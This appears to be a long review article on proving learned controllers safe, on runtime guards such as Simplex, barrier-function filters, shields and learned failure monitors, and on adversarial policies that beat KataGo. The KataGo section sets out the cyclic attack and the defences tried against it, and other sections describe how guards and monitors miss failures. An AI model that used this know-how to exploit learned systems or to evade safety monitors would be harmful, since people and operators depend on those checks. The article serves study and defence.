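The largest controller that any tool proved safe thus has 12 states, but the largest that Sasaki and colleagues identify as trained by reinforcement learning has four. The quadrotor proof covers five seconds of flight and assumes that the aircraft starts perfectly level, without any rotation. The tool that failed on the full benchmark succeeded only after its developers narrowed the range of starting positions and speeds a hundredfold in each of six dimensions.

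From 2025 to 2026, the tools improved mostly in speed. One cut its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14, but the set of benchmarks they could solve hardly changed.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, did prove safety for a version of the docking task, using a different type of controller. It divides the possible states into a grid of cells and picks one action for each cell, so the verifier can look up the exact action without bounding a network's output. When a proof fails, their program looks for a safer action in the cell where the problem appears. If it is already too late for any action there to keep the system safe, the program goes back a step and tries again. The repair changes only the cells it needs to. In one docking controller, it changed 3,309 cells, fewer than one in 100,000.

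They also applied the method to five cruise controllers, each described by just two quantities, the distance to the car in front and the relative speed. Given only a definition of a collision, the method took about 19 seconds to verify and repair each controller, and the proofs hold however long the controller runs. Ordinary retraining was less reliable. After 200,000 further steps with a method meant to improve safety, none of the five comparison controllers passed every test run.

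### "Probably approximately safe"

A standard barrier certificate requires equations for how the system moves. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, construct a weaker kind from recorded trajectories. They train a policy on images and train a second network to compress each image into a short list of numbers. They then record 1,000 trajectories, label each safe or unsafe, and fit two barriers to the compressed data. The strict barrier encloses a small region from which few trajectories become unsafe, and the lenient one encloses a larger region. They train the policy further from starting points that tend to lead into the region between the two barriers, then refit the barriers.

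"Approximately" means that the policy may break the safety rule in some fraction ε of trajectories. "Probably" means that the stated limits on ε have a probability of at most δ of being wrong, because the sampled trajectories might be unrepresentative by chance. Prashant and Easwaran set δ to 0.1%. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the limits were 11% and 41% after the initial training and 9% and 18% after the extra training, which still allows for a policy that breaks the rule in nearly one trajectory in five. Further training with PPO alone left the limits at 20% and 45%. For a pole balanced on a cart, the extra training narrowed them from 21% and 48% to 10% and 15%.

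The theorem behind the method also shows how much data a stronger claim would take. In the most favourable case, a barrier with a single adjustable parameter and no unsafe trajectories, it requires

(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ,

where N is the number of trajectories. This is the formula that Kalra and Paddock used for road tests. With 1,000 trajectories and δ = 0.1%, the lowest ε one can claim is about 0.7%, and a claim of one in a million would take about 6.9 million trajectories. The paper's simplified version of the theorem gives an ε of zero in this case, which cannot be right, so its published limits may be somewhat too low.

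The guarantee also assumes that every initial state is safe and that the recorded trajectories resemble those in real use. In return, the method works on images and needs no equations of motion. Other researchers make a similar trade-off for systems with many states. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026), for example, checks policies for a 12-state quadrotor using preset error and confidence levels, so its guarantee appears to be statistical too.

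### Computing cost

A street full of cars and pedestrians has far more than four states. One tool verified the quadrotor benchmark by dividing the starting states into 1,024 boxes and checking each one. Cutting each of the 12 dimensions into eight pieces would have produced about 69 billion boxes.

Supporters reply that engineers can train policies that are easier to verify. The two obstacle-avoiding robots in the table have networks of the same size, but the developers trained one network on whole sets of nearby states instead of single points. One tool needed 412 seconds to verify the standard network and 2.3 seconds to verify the other. Engineers can also prove safety before the agent learns. In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026), each of a small number of control rules provably keeps a hovering quadcopter within the same safe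 set, and the agent learns only which rule to use when. Whatever it learns is safe in the model of the quadcopter, but it can only do what the rules allow.

Approximation is much faster than exact verification but does not provide certainty. Marzari and colleagues report that exactly mapping every unsafe input of a small collision-avoidance network took 6,352 seconds, while a sampling-based method found about 90% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds. The faster result is useful for deciding what to retrain, but it does not show that the remaining inputs are safe.

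Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to do much of the work of writing proofs. People would not have to trust those systems, because a program of a few hundred lines can check a finished proof. Verifiers can have bugs, and the 2025 contest deducted 150 points for a wrong answer and awarded 10 for a correct one. Automated provers would help most where a manageable proof exists but nobody has found it, and would not help where the bounds are too loose or the policy is unsafe.

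### Loose bounds

Small overestimates can grow quickly when a program repeats them at every step. Suppose a controller halves a machine's distance x from its target at each step by adding −x/2. If x starts between −1 and 1, it is within about 0.001 of the target after ten steps. A program that bounds x and the correction separately assumes the correction could be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5, whatever x is, so it puts the next x between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps its range runs from about −58 to 58, and it can't prove that the machine is safe even though the machine is stable.

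Similarly, the simulated spacecraft in the docking benchmark seemed stable, but one tool's reachable set grew out of control. Another tool could prove the specification only after its developers halved the range of starting speeds.

A failed proof can still be useful. One of Kresse and colleagues' controllers steered a simulated car through 1,000 runs without an unsafe event, but their analysis found a possible violation after three steps. They do not know whether this was a real danger that the runs missed or a product of loose bounds. The runs could not settle the question, since 1,000 safe runs rule out only failure rates above about 0.3% at 95% confidence. Their program changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. If the danger was not real, the only drawback was a slightly different policy in situations that almost never arise. The same caution would be a bigger problem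 in heavy traffic, where a car that treats every imaginable conflict as real might never pull out of a side road.

### Specifications for camera images

Engineers can define a collision in terms of positions and sizes, but nobody has a formula for which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. A verifier therefore cannot check the rule "brake whenever the image shows a pedestrian."

Researchers often prove something narrower, that small changes to the pixels of a given image don't alter the network's answer. One benchmark in the 2025 contest allows each pixel to change by 1/255 of its range. It uses vision transformers, a modern design, but limits them to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and these networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Such a proof doesn't cover fog, glare or a pedestrian in an unusual costume, all of which change the pixels far more.

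Another approach is to put an image generator in front of the policy. The contest included a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera. The generator draws the view of the taxiway from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The verifier therefore handles four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. The proof covers every image the generator can draw within the limits set for those inputs, but it doesn't cover a puddle or a parked fuel truck if the generator never draws one.

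Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing the specification for the whole vehicle. "Never hit a pedestrian" is precise even if "recognise every pedestrian" is not. This solves how to state the goal, but the world model must then describe how often and in what circumstances the camera system fails to recognise a pedestrian. Engineers would have to measure that, and they would again have little data for rare circumstances.

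### The model and the world

A correct proof may not protect anyone if its model of the world is wrong. The equations in the quadrotor benchmark leave out wind, which caused most of the failures of the delivery drone that Senczyszyn and colleagues tested. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists producing correct and useful models of the learning environment as a current challenge.

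Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. A model can also include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps an hour, so with ε at one in a million, the guaranteed probability of an hour's safe driving is only 96.5%. Guaranteeing a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour would require ε to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The true risk may be much lower, because an error in the model does not always cause an accident, but the proof cannot show that. Engineers also could not establish such a small ε by observation alone, for the same reasons that they cannot establish a tiny failure rate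 by driving.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose giving each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. If the set includes a pedestrian who jumps in front of the car at the last moment, no moving car can be proved safe. The proof applies only if people don't do what the set leaves out. Someone therefore has to decide which behaviours a car must cope with, and that depends partly on how much risk is acceptable.

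They also argue that if AI systems become able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, accurate world models must be possible. That may be true of the advanced systems they mainly have in mind, but a car can kill someone without any ability to plan, because it is heavy and fast. The danger it poses is therefore not evidence that anyone can model a city street accurately.

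Their most practical answer is to check the assumptions while the system runs. In their outline of a self-driving car, monitors detect conditions outside the world model, such as unexpected weather, and a backup system with a shorter list of safety rules then takes over. Engineers would have to prove that the backup is safe under weaker assumptions than the main policy needs, and the monitors would have to detect in time that the main policy's assumptions no longer hold.

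## The view that a simple guard should override the learned policy

Proving that a whole learned policy is safe is hard, but engineers may not need to if they add a runtime guard, a separate, simpler mechanism that blocks or replaces unsafe actions while the system runs. The policy may then stay incomplete, as long as the guard prevents its worst actions and is simple enough to check thoroughly.

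F-16 fighters already carry such a guard, although it overrides human pilots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a flight in May 2016 on which a student pilot passed out in a hard turn. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

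Auto GCAS worked without any information about why the aircraft was diving. A guard for a learned policy likewise needs no information about the policy's network. Checking the guard therefore gets no harder as the network grows, and engineers do not have to repeat the check each time they retrain the policy.

Suppose a policy attempts a dangerous action once in 1,000 hours, and the guard fails to stop one in 10,000 of these. The combined system would then have an accident once in ten million hours. Showing this directly would take about 30 million hours of driving by the 3/p rule for failure-free tests, but about 30,000 staged dangers would be enough to support the guard's failure rate. Testing the guard this way works only if the staged dangers resemble the ones the policy really causes, and much of the argument about guards is about whether they do.

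### The Simplex architecture

In the Simplex architecture, an untrusted controller, such as a learned policy, normally runs the machine, and a monitor switches between it and a trusted backup. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the backup typically does something simple, such as stopping the machine, and engineers have to design the switching rule for each use. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls it fundamental to Simplex that the backup does not have to match the policy's abilities. In a self-driving car, for example, the backup might only be able to brake and pull over.

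The monitor has to act well before a crash, because no controller can save a car that is two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour. Hobbs and colleagues therefore count a state as safe only if the backup could avoid an accident from then on. Before each action, the monitor predicts the state that would follow. It allows the action if that state is safe and otherwise hands control to the backup. A machine that starts in a safe state then stays in safe states, because both the permitted actions and the backup lead to safe states. This holds for any policy, however bad, provided the monitor's predictions are correct.

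In the classic version, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues added a way to return control to a neural network and retrain it after its mistakes. Returning control too readily can make the machine switch rapidly between the network and the backup, a fault known as chattering. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports rare safety violations by an older switching guard on a simulated vehicle and attributes them to chattering at the edge of the safe region. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground.

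### A car approaching an obstacle

A simple guard might have only one job, such as stopping a car before it hits a stationary obstacle. If the car is travelling at v = 20 m/s and brakes at a = 5 m/s², its stopping distance is v²/(2a) = 400/10 = 40 metres. If the guard takes 0.1 seconds to apply the brakes, the car travels another 2 metres first, so the guard must act when the obstacle is 42 metres away.

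If the road is wet and the tyres can manage only 3 metres per second squared, the guard still acts at 42 metres, which leaves 40 metres for braking. The car reaches the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 3 × 40), or 12.6 metres per second, which is about 28 miles an hour. To stop in time, the guard would have had to act at 69 metres. It acts too late because its model of the road overstates the tyres' grip, even though its software has no bug.

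On a dry road, the car can still crash if its sensors first detect the obstacle at 25 metres. It then has 23 metres to brake and hits the obstacle at 13 metres per second. If the sensors never detect the obstacle, the guard does nothing, and the car hits it at full speed unless the policy happens to brake.

Engineers could have the guard always assume a wet road. It would then stop the car in both kinds of weather, but on a dry road it would brake 27 metres earlier than necessary. Hobbs and colleagues describe the general remedy, which is to include a range of possible disturbances in the model and require the guard to be safe for all of them. A wider range protects against more disturbances but leaves the policy less freedom.

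### Control barrier functions

Switching straight to full braking is abrupt. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) develops a gentler guard with cars in mind. The guard uses a function much like the barrier certificates that can prove a whole policy safe, but uses it to determine which actions are acceptable at each moment.

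For the car on a dry road, ignoring the delay, the earlier barrier certificate will do: h = d − v²/10, the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. The guard requires that

rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The margin h may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, so it never falls below zero. If the car brakes at b metres per second squared, h changes at a rate of v(b/5 − 1), and the requirement becomes

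b ≥ 5(1 − αh/v).

With v = 20 and α = 0.5, the guard allows the following:

| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | Minimum braking |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | None; the car may accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | None, but the car may not accelerate |
| 60 m | 20 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | 5 m/s² |

When the obstacle is 60 metres away, the guard raises the policy's braking from 1 metre per second squared to 2.5, but would leave braking of 3 unchanged. When an action has several parts, such as steering and braking, the guard finds the permitted action closest to the policy's choice by solving a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program.

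Sometimes the system cannot carry out any action the guard permits. On the wet road, the guard would require braking of 5 at 40 metres, but the brakes can deliver only 3. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions that rule out such conflicts, but only for systems with linear equations of motion, and engineers must still know the true limits of the brakes.

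### Shields computed from a model

A shield permits or blocks each action according to a model of the environment and its dangers. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) developed the method for reinforcement-learning agents. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues review later research on it in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

Their running example is a delivery drone on a grid of cells, where wind may blow it off course. Engineers first mark the cells that contain buildings. An algorithm then marks every cell from which the wind could force the drone into a marked cell, whatever the drone does. For instance, it marks an empty cell where the drone can fly only north or east and the wind can carry it into a building either way. The algorithm repeats this step until it finds no more cells to mark. In each unmarked cell, the drone has at least one action that keeps it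 out of the marked cells in any wind, and the shield permits all such actions.

This guarantee is absolute within the model, but it treats a freak gust of wind as if it were as likely as an ordinary breeze. A probabilistic shield instead permits an action if the agent could still keep the chance of an accident within a limit over a fixed number of steps. The shield checks each action separately, so the total risk can exceed the limit. Suppose the limit is 10%, and each of four steps offers a safe action and one with a 10% chance of a crash. The shield permits the risky action every time, because the agent could always act safely afterwards. A policy that takes it at all four steps crashes with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Könighofer and colleagues accept this weakness because stricter alternatives tend to be too cautious or hard to compute.

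They also report two experiments with simulated drones. In the first, another drone could try to collide with the one making deliveries. The agent without a shield eventually learned to avoid collisions. The shielded agent never collided and learned the task in a fraction of the time.

In the second experiment, each cell had a 5% chance of wind pushing the drone off course. Without a shield, the agent learned to take the shortest and narrowest route between the buildings. With shields that limited risk to 3% or 5% over 20 steps, it stayed slightly further from the walls, learned faster and received more reward than without one. With a limit of zero, it flew around the buildings and received less reward.

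The researchers computed the shields from models of the same small grid worlds they tested them in. The calculation therefore guaranteed that the first experiment would have no collisions, so that result is not evidence about real flight. The faster learning is more informative because the calculation did not guarantee it.

The review lists several drawbacks of shields. A shield does not protect against dangers that its model leaves out. Realistic models may also be too large to compute with, although current methods can handle billions of states and engineers can leave out details that don't affect safety. A shield can speed up learning, but it can also slow it, because visiting unsafe states may help an agent generalise. An agent that has never experienced danger may depend entirely on its shield.

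A guard also changes which situations the policy reaches. If engineers add one only after training, its corrections may take the machine into states that were rare in training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) therefore keep the guard on while a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk, and train the policy to need fewer corrections.

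### Guards that learn

Nobody can write an exact rule for when a walking robot is about to fall, so Ju and colleagues train their guard as well as the policy. The guard is a safety critic, a neural network that predicts future failures. An earlier version, in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), is trained to overestimate the probability of failure so that it errs more often on the side of caution.

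A learned guard, such as a safety critic, can share the policy's blind spots. If neither was trained on flooded roads, the critic may rate a flooded road as safe for the same reason that the policy drives into it. Ju and colleagues also point out that failures become scarce in the critic's training data as the policy improves, so the critic may forget earlier ones. They store past failures separately and include a fixed share of them in every training batch, but this does not add new kinds of failure.

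An untrained critic also has to encounter violations before it can learn to prevent them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) includes a simulated map where an agent had to avoid a military zone and the area around a school. On that map, a critic that learned alongside the policy had 87% and 83% fewer total violations than two other methods. Training the critic in advance reduced violations nearly to zero.

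*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make critics less cautious without making them less safe. The critic adds pessimism mainly where it is uncertain and predicts high costs. It also adjusts its most uncertain estimates towards its more certain estimates for similar situations. It influences the policy during training but does not block actions afterwards, so it is not a runtime guard in the full sense.

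The paper reports about 40% fewer safety violations, measured by cost, a penalty that accumulates over an episode when the agent breaks a safety constraint. The table gives average reward and cost for two tasks in which a simulated car has to press buttons while avoiding hazards.

| Training method | Reward, easier task | Cost, easier task | Reward, harder task | Cost, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
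| No safety critic | 6.20 | 9.50 | 7.51 | 10.30 |
| Ordinary critic | 5.12 | 5.96 | 2.48 | 4.04 |
| Conservative critic | 5.48 | 5.57 | 6.45 | 6.49 |
| Uncertainty-aware critic | 6.38 | 6.01 | 7.69 | 6.32 |

The reductions of 37% and 39% are relative to an agent with no safety critic. Older critics reduced cost by as much or more, but unlike the new one, they lost reward. With a cost of about 6 per episode, the agent still broke the rules routinely, so these results are weak evidence about accidents that should happen once in a million hours.

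### How well a failure monitor recognises new failures

A learned monitor could instead warn of trouble and leave the response to a backup. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) trained such a monitor for robot arms. One network estimates from the camera images whether the current attempt is going wrong. A second predicts how the scene will look after the policy's next actions and estimates the risk in that predicted scene. The monitor raises an alarm if either estimate crosses a threshold set from successful attempts.

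Liu and colleagues use two main measures. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of failed attempts that set off an alarm and the share of successful attempts that did not. A monitor that always or never raises an alarm scores 0.5. The *time-weighted* version gives less credit for later alarms. An alarm halfway through a failed attempt earns half a point, and one at the end earns nothing.

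| Simulated tasks | Balanced accuracy | Time-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Included in training | 0.770 | 0.701 |
| Three unseen tasks | 0.677 | 0.568 |

In one test on familiar tasks, the monitor caught 62 of 75 failures and raised false alarms in 21 of 75 successful attempts. On the unseen tasks, its balanced accuracy of 0.677 was the best of six monitors. A monitor could get that score by catching 68% of failures and raising false alarms in 32% of successes. Its time-weighted score of 0.568 is only slightly better than the 0.5 that a monitor would get by never raising an alarm, and scores varied by about 0.06 between training runs. The researchers also set the alarm thresholds using successful attempts at the unseen tasks, which gave the monitor some information about those tasks before the test.

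These robots failed often, which raises the share of alarms that are correct. If only one attempt in 10,000 failed, a monitor with the same error rates would raise about 4,700 false alarms for every correct one. Liu and colleagues also tested the monitor on a physical robot, where it did better on tasks it had trained for. They only recorded its alarms, so the experiment does not show whether acting on them would have prevented any failures.

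### Needless interventions

Even a well-designed guard can intervene too often. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares methods on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A safety filter prevented every violation but earned a reward of about 1,170. The paper's own method, which learns the task and the safety constraint together, earned 3,267 with almost no violations.

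People may also switch off a guard that annoys them. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. To find out what counts as interference, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided that Auto GCAS should act only when less than 1.5 seconds were left to start a successful recovery.

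The guard can wait that long because the aircraft's recovery is predictable and the ground does not move. A guard for a car in traffic needs a larger margin because it has to allow for what other drivers might do. Engineers can choose how the guard uses that margin. In the car example, raising α from 0.5 to 2 makes the guard first require braking at 50 metres instead of 80, but then increase the braking more sharply. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar adjustable setting for a wider range of industrial systems.

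A more capable backup also reduces needless interventions because it can rescue the machine from more situations. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated vehicle followed its intended path with 46% less sideways error under a guard with a learned backup than under a more conservative version of the guard. The vehicle had no safety violations in the tests with either version.

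### When there is no safe state to return to

A delivery robot can reach a safe state by stopping, and a drone can often do so by landing. An aeroplane cannot stop in flight, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest that its backup controller fly it in circles clear of obstacles, and that a spacecraft's backup controller move it to a safe orbit. It is harder to find a safe state for a car in the fast lane with a lorry close behind, or for a walking robot in the middle of a step.

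A guard can deal with this by allowing an action only if it has already found a route from the resulting state to a safe one. If it can't find a new route at the next step, it follows the previous one. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that with such checks even the backup can be a neural network that hasn't been proved safe. In the paper's simulations, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16s despite sometimes producing unsafe commands. But if the lorry does something that the guard's model excluded, the stored route may no longer be safe.

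Könighofer and colleagues recommend a fallback, such as braking, landing or taking the least dangerous action available, for machines that end up outside the safe region anyway. This may reduce the harm, but the guard's safety guarantee no longer applies. Guards can also conflict. An aircraft might have to enter forbidden airspace to avoid hitting the ground, so engineers have to decide in advance which rule takes priority.

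### Dependence on perception

A shield can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision", but Könighofer and colleagues note that it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. This limitation matters most when the policy and the guard use the same sensors. In the earlier example, the guard failed to stop one dangerous action in 10,000. Suppose 1% of the policy's dangerous actions happen because the cameras missed an obstacle. A guard that relies on the same cameras will miss those obstacles too, so accidents will happen about once in 100,000 hours instead of once in ten million.

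Engineers can build checks into the guard. Hobbs and colleagues describe software that looks for missing signals and implausible readings, and Auto GCAS does not start a recovery if a system it depends on has failed. This prevents the guard from flying an aircraft into the ground because of a faulty sensor, but it leaves the aircraft unprotected. When observations are uncertain, a shield can permit only actions that are safe in every state the machine might be in, which makes it more cautious.

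A separate sensor, such as radar, offers more protection. If it independently misses 1% of the obstacles that the cameras miss, the accident rate in the example falls to about one in five million hours. But heavy spray or an unusual object might cause both sensors to fail at once, and engineers would need a lot of testing to show that this is rare enough.

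## Do hidden failures disappear as average performance rises?

More training usually raises a policy's average performance, but people disagree about whether it reduces undiscovered failures as well as ordinary ones. If it does, developers may only need to keep training. Otherwise, a policy can improve on every benchmark and remain just as likely to kill someone in a situation the benchmarks don't cover.

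A policy's average-case performance is how well it does on average across a distribution of situations, and its worst-case performance is how well it does in the situation it handles worst. Researchers estimate the worst case in a game by training an *adversarial policy*, an agent rewarded only for beating one particular opponent. Its success gives a lower bound on that opponent's *exploitability*, which is how much more the best possible attacker could gain than it would if both sides played perfectly.

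The most detailed evidence comes from Go, where robustness should be relatively easy to achieve. The best programs play far better than people, an attacker can only place a stone or pass, and self-play already trains each program against an opponent that is trying to win. An idealised form of self-play provably arrives at a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search, measured in *visits* per move, then explores how the game might continue. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at a few hundred visits.

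The attacker started with random weights and played against frozen copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. It faced weak early versions first and stronger ones as it improved. It could run KataGo's network on any board position, which helped it predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a second attacker, which found the *cyclic attack*.

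In Go, a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The cyclic attacker builds a small group and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a connected ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could still save its stones, but its network rates the ring as safe and it plays elsewhere. The attacker closes the last gaps and captures the ring, which usually decides the game. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

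At 4,096 visits, where it plays far above human strength, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. Its loss rate fell slowly with more search, to 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. In five positions from games it had lost, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

Human amateurs beat the attacker, so it is not a strong Go player. Training it took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

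Two other superhuman programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games, then won 14 of 15 games without computer help against a leading KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since beaten several more programs in the same way.

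KataGo's developer, David Wu, explains the fault in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Rings of this kind are very rare in self-play, so the network evaluates them using rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups but fail for rings. A person usually grasps the difference after a few examples. KataGo had trained for more than 15,000 processor-days and still had the combination of rarity and bad extrapolation that causes failures in driving policies.

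### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, each against the original attacker and new ones trained to beat the defended program.

KataGo's developers had already begun the simplest defence. They started 0.08% of self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from hand-made positions containing rings.

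The second defence alternated between training KataGo and training its attacker for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The researchers then trained the attacker to beat the improved KataGo.

For the third, the researchers replaced the convolutional network KataGo used with a vision transformer. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might have trouble with large rings, while a vision transformer can relate distant points directly. They trained the transformer from scratch by self-play until it reached about the level of the best human players.

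The table shows how often the attackers won. The new attackers faced programs using 65,536 visits per move. The 27% figure comes from a companion article in *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024).

| Defence | Original attacker | New attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions (December 2023 network) | 0% | 27% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few percent at most | 42% |
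| Vision transformer | 2.5%, at 512 visits | 78% |

When KataGo's developer added positions from the new attacks to the training data, the researchers trained another attacker, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at the same level of search.

Most of the reliable new attacks were again cyclic. They differed in the size of the ring or the shape of the group inside it, but a person would find them about equally easy to defend against. The exception was the "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives up two stones in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board prevents it from recapturing. That attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but won much less often against deeper search.

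In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer argues that which variant each attacker finds is somewhat arbitrary. Rings can vary in size, in the number of empty points around them, in whether the group inside is alive, and in many other ways, so the number of combinations is enormous. An attacker can keep winning with one or two weak combinations without finding the rest, so fixing the ones it found leaves many others in place.

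The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a newly trained attacker that used less than 5% of the defended program's computing budget won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The attacker that won 42% at 65,536 visits had used 26% of the budget. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, and they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. The obstacle is finding those attacks, because training the attackers in the arms race took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders.

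Later work has improved on these results without settling whether a defence can last. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers and cut the attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24%. However, they measured this on 24 recorded games, and the vision transformer had also done well against an old attack before losing to a new one. KataGo now has transformer networks that play more strongly, according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*. KataGo's developer, David Wu, says it now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge, but he still considers the underlying problem unsolved.

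### What the Go results imply for other systems

One reading is that these attacks reveal little about ordinary risk. KataGo's 97% loss rate against an opponent trained to make it lose does not predict how often it would lose to anyone else. Players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before, so it must have come up very rarely in ordinary play.

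On the other reading, the attacks show that a good average can hide failures. The attacker made only legal moves, KataGo had played a vast number of games against itself, and its own estimates gave no warning. Suppose rings came up by chance in one game in 100,000 and KataGo lost every one of those games. No Go player would notice, but a car that killed someone on one ten-mile trip in 100,000 would be about 90 times as deadly per mile as American traffic was in 2025.

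A simple model shows that the two readings are compatible. Suppose the k-th most common situation has a frequency proportional to 1/k², and a policy masters each situation after encountering it a fixed number of times. With 100 times as much training, the policy masters about ten times as many situations, and the total frequency of those it has not mastered falls to about a tenth. Reducing that total a thousandfold takes a million times as much training. If frequency falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/k^1.5, the same reduction takes a billion times as much. *Effective Frontiers* (2026), a theoretical paper on how learning improves with scale, likewise finds that progress is slower when more of the data consists of rare patterns.

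In this model, natural failures become rarer with training. But an attacker needs only one situation that the agent hasn't mastered and that the attacker can bring about, so the attacker might still win nearly every time even when natural failures are a thousand times rarer. Training mainly makes that situation harder to find.

Which reading matters more for a physical system depends on whether anything is searching for its faults. For a drone that inspects crops in a fenced field, the natural failure rate is the relevant figure, because wind gusts occur independently of the drone's weaknesses. An adversarial policy is useful in this case only for finding faults.

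How often a failure occurs by chance is a poor guide to its risk when people can gain from causing it, as a thief might by stopping a delivery robot. A fault that has never occurred by chance could occur every day once someone publishes instructions for triggering it, and it would affect every copy of the policy. The Go expert learned the attack from game records alone. A thief might not have a copy of the robot's network to practise on, but the attacks on Leela Zero and ELF show that a weakness found in one system can exist in others.

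Ordinary traffic falls in between. Few drivers want to cause a crash, but they may learn that a driverless car always gives way and start cutting in front of it. A planning agent can also lead itself into failures, because it tends to pick actions whose results its model overestimates.

The worst case is not informative for a car, because a determined driver can ram any vehicle. A fairer test would count only failures that a competent human would have avoided. Tseng and colleagues use a similar standard for Go, calling a program "human robust" if nobody can make it commit a losing blunder that a human would avoid.

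### Worst cases in larger and better-trained models

Some recent measurements support the view that hidden failures disappear as average performance rises. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, an agent that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by self-play. New opponents trained to exploit frozen versions of Solly won about 1.0 units per round against an early version but only about 0.25 against later ones. Solly became harder to exploit as it trained, though it was still exploitable and the test used a small version of the game.

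Search also helps outside Go. In a digital card game, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that adding search reduced exploitability by 21 to 28 percentage points. Quadrupling the network's size did not raise its win rate.

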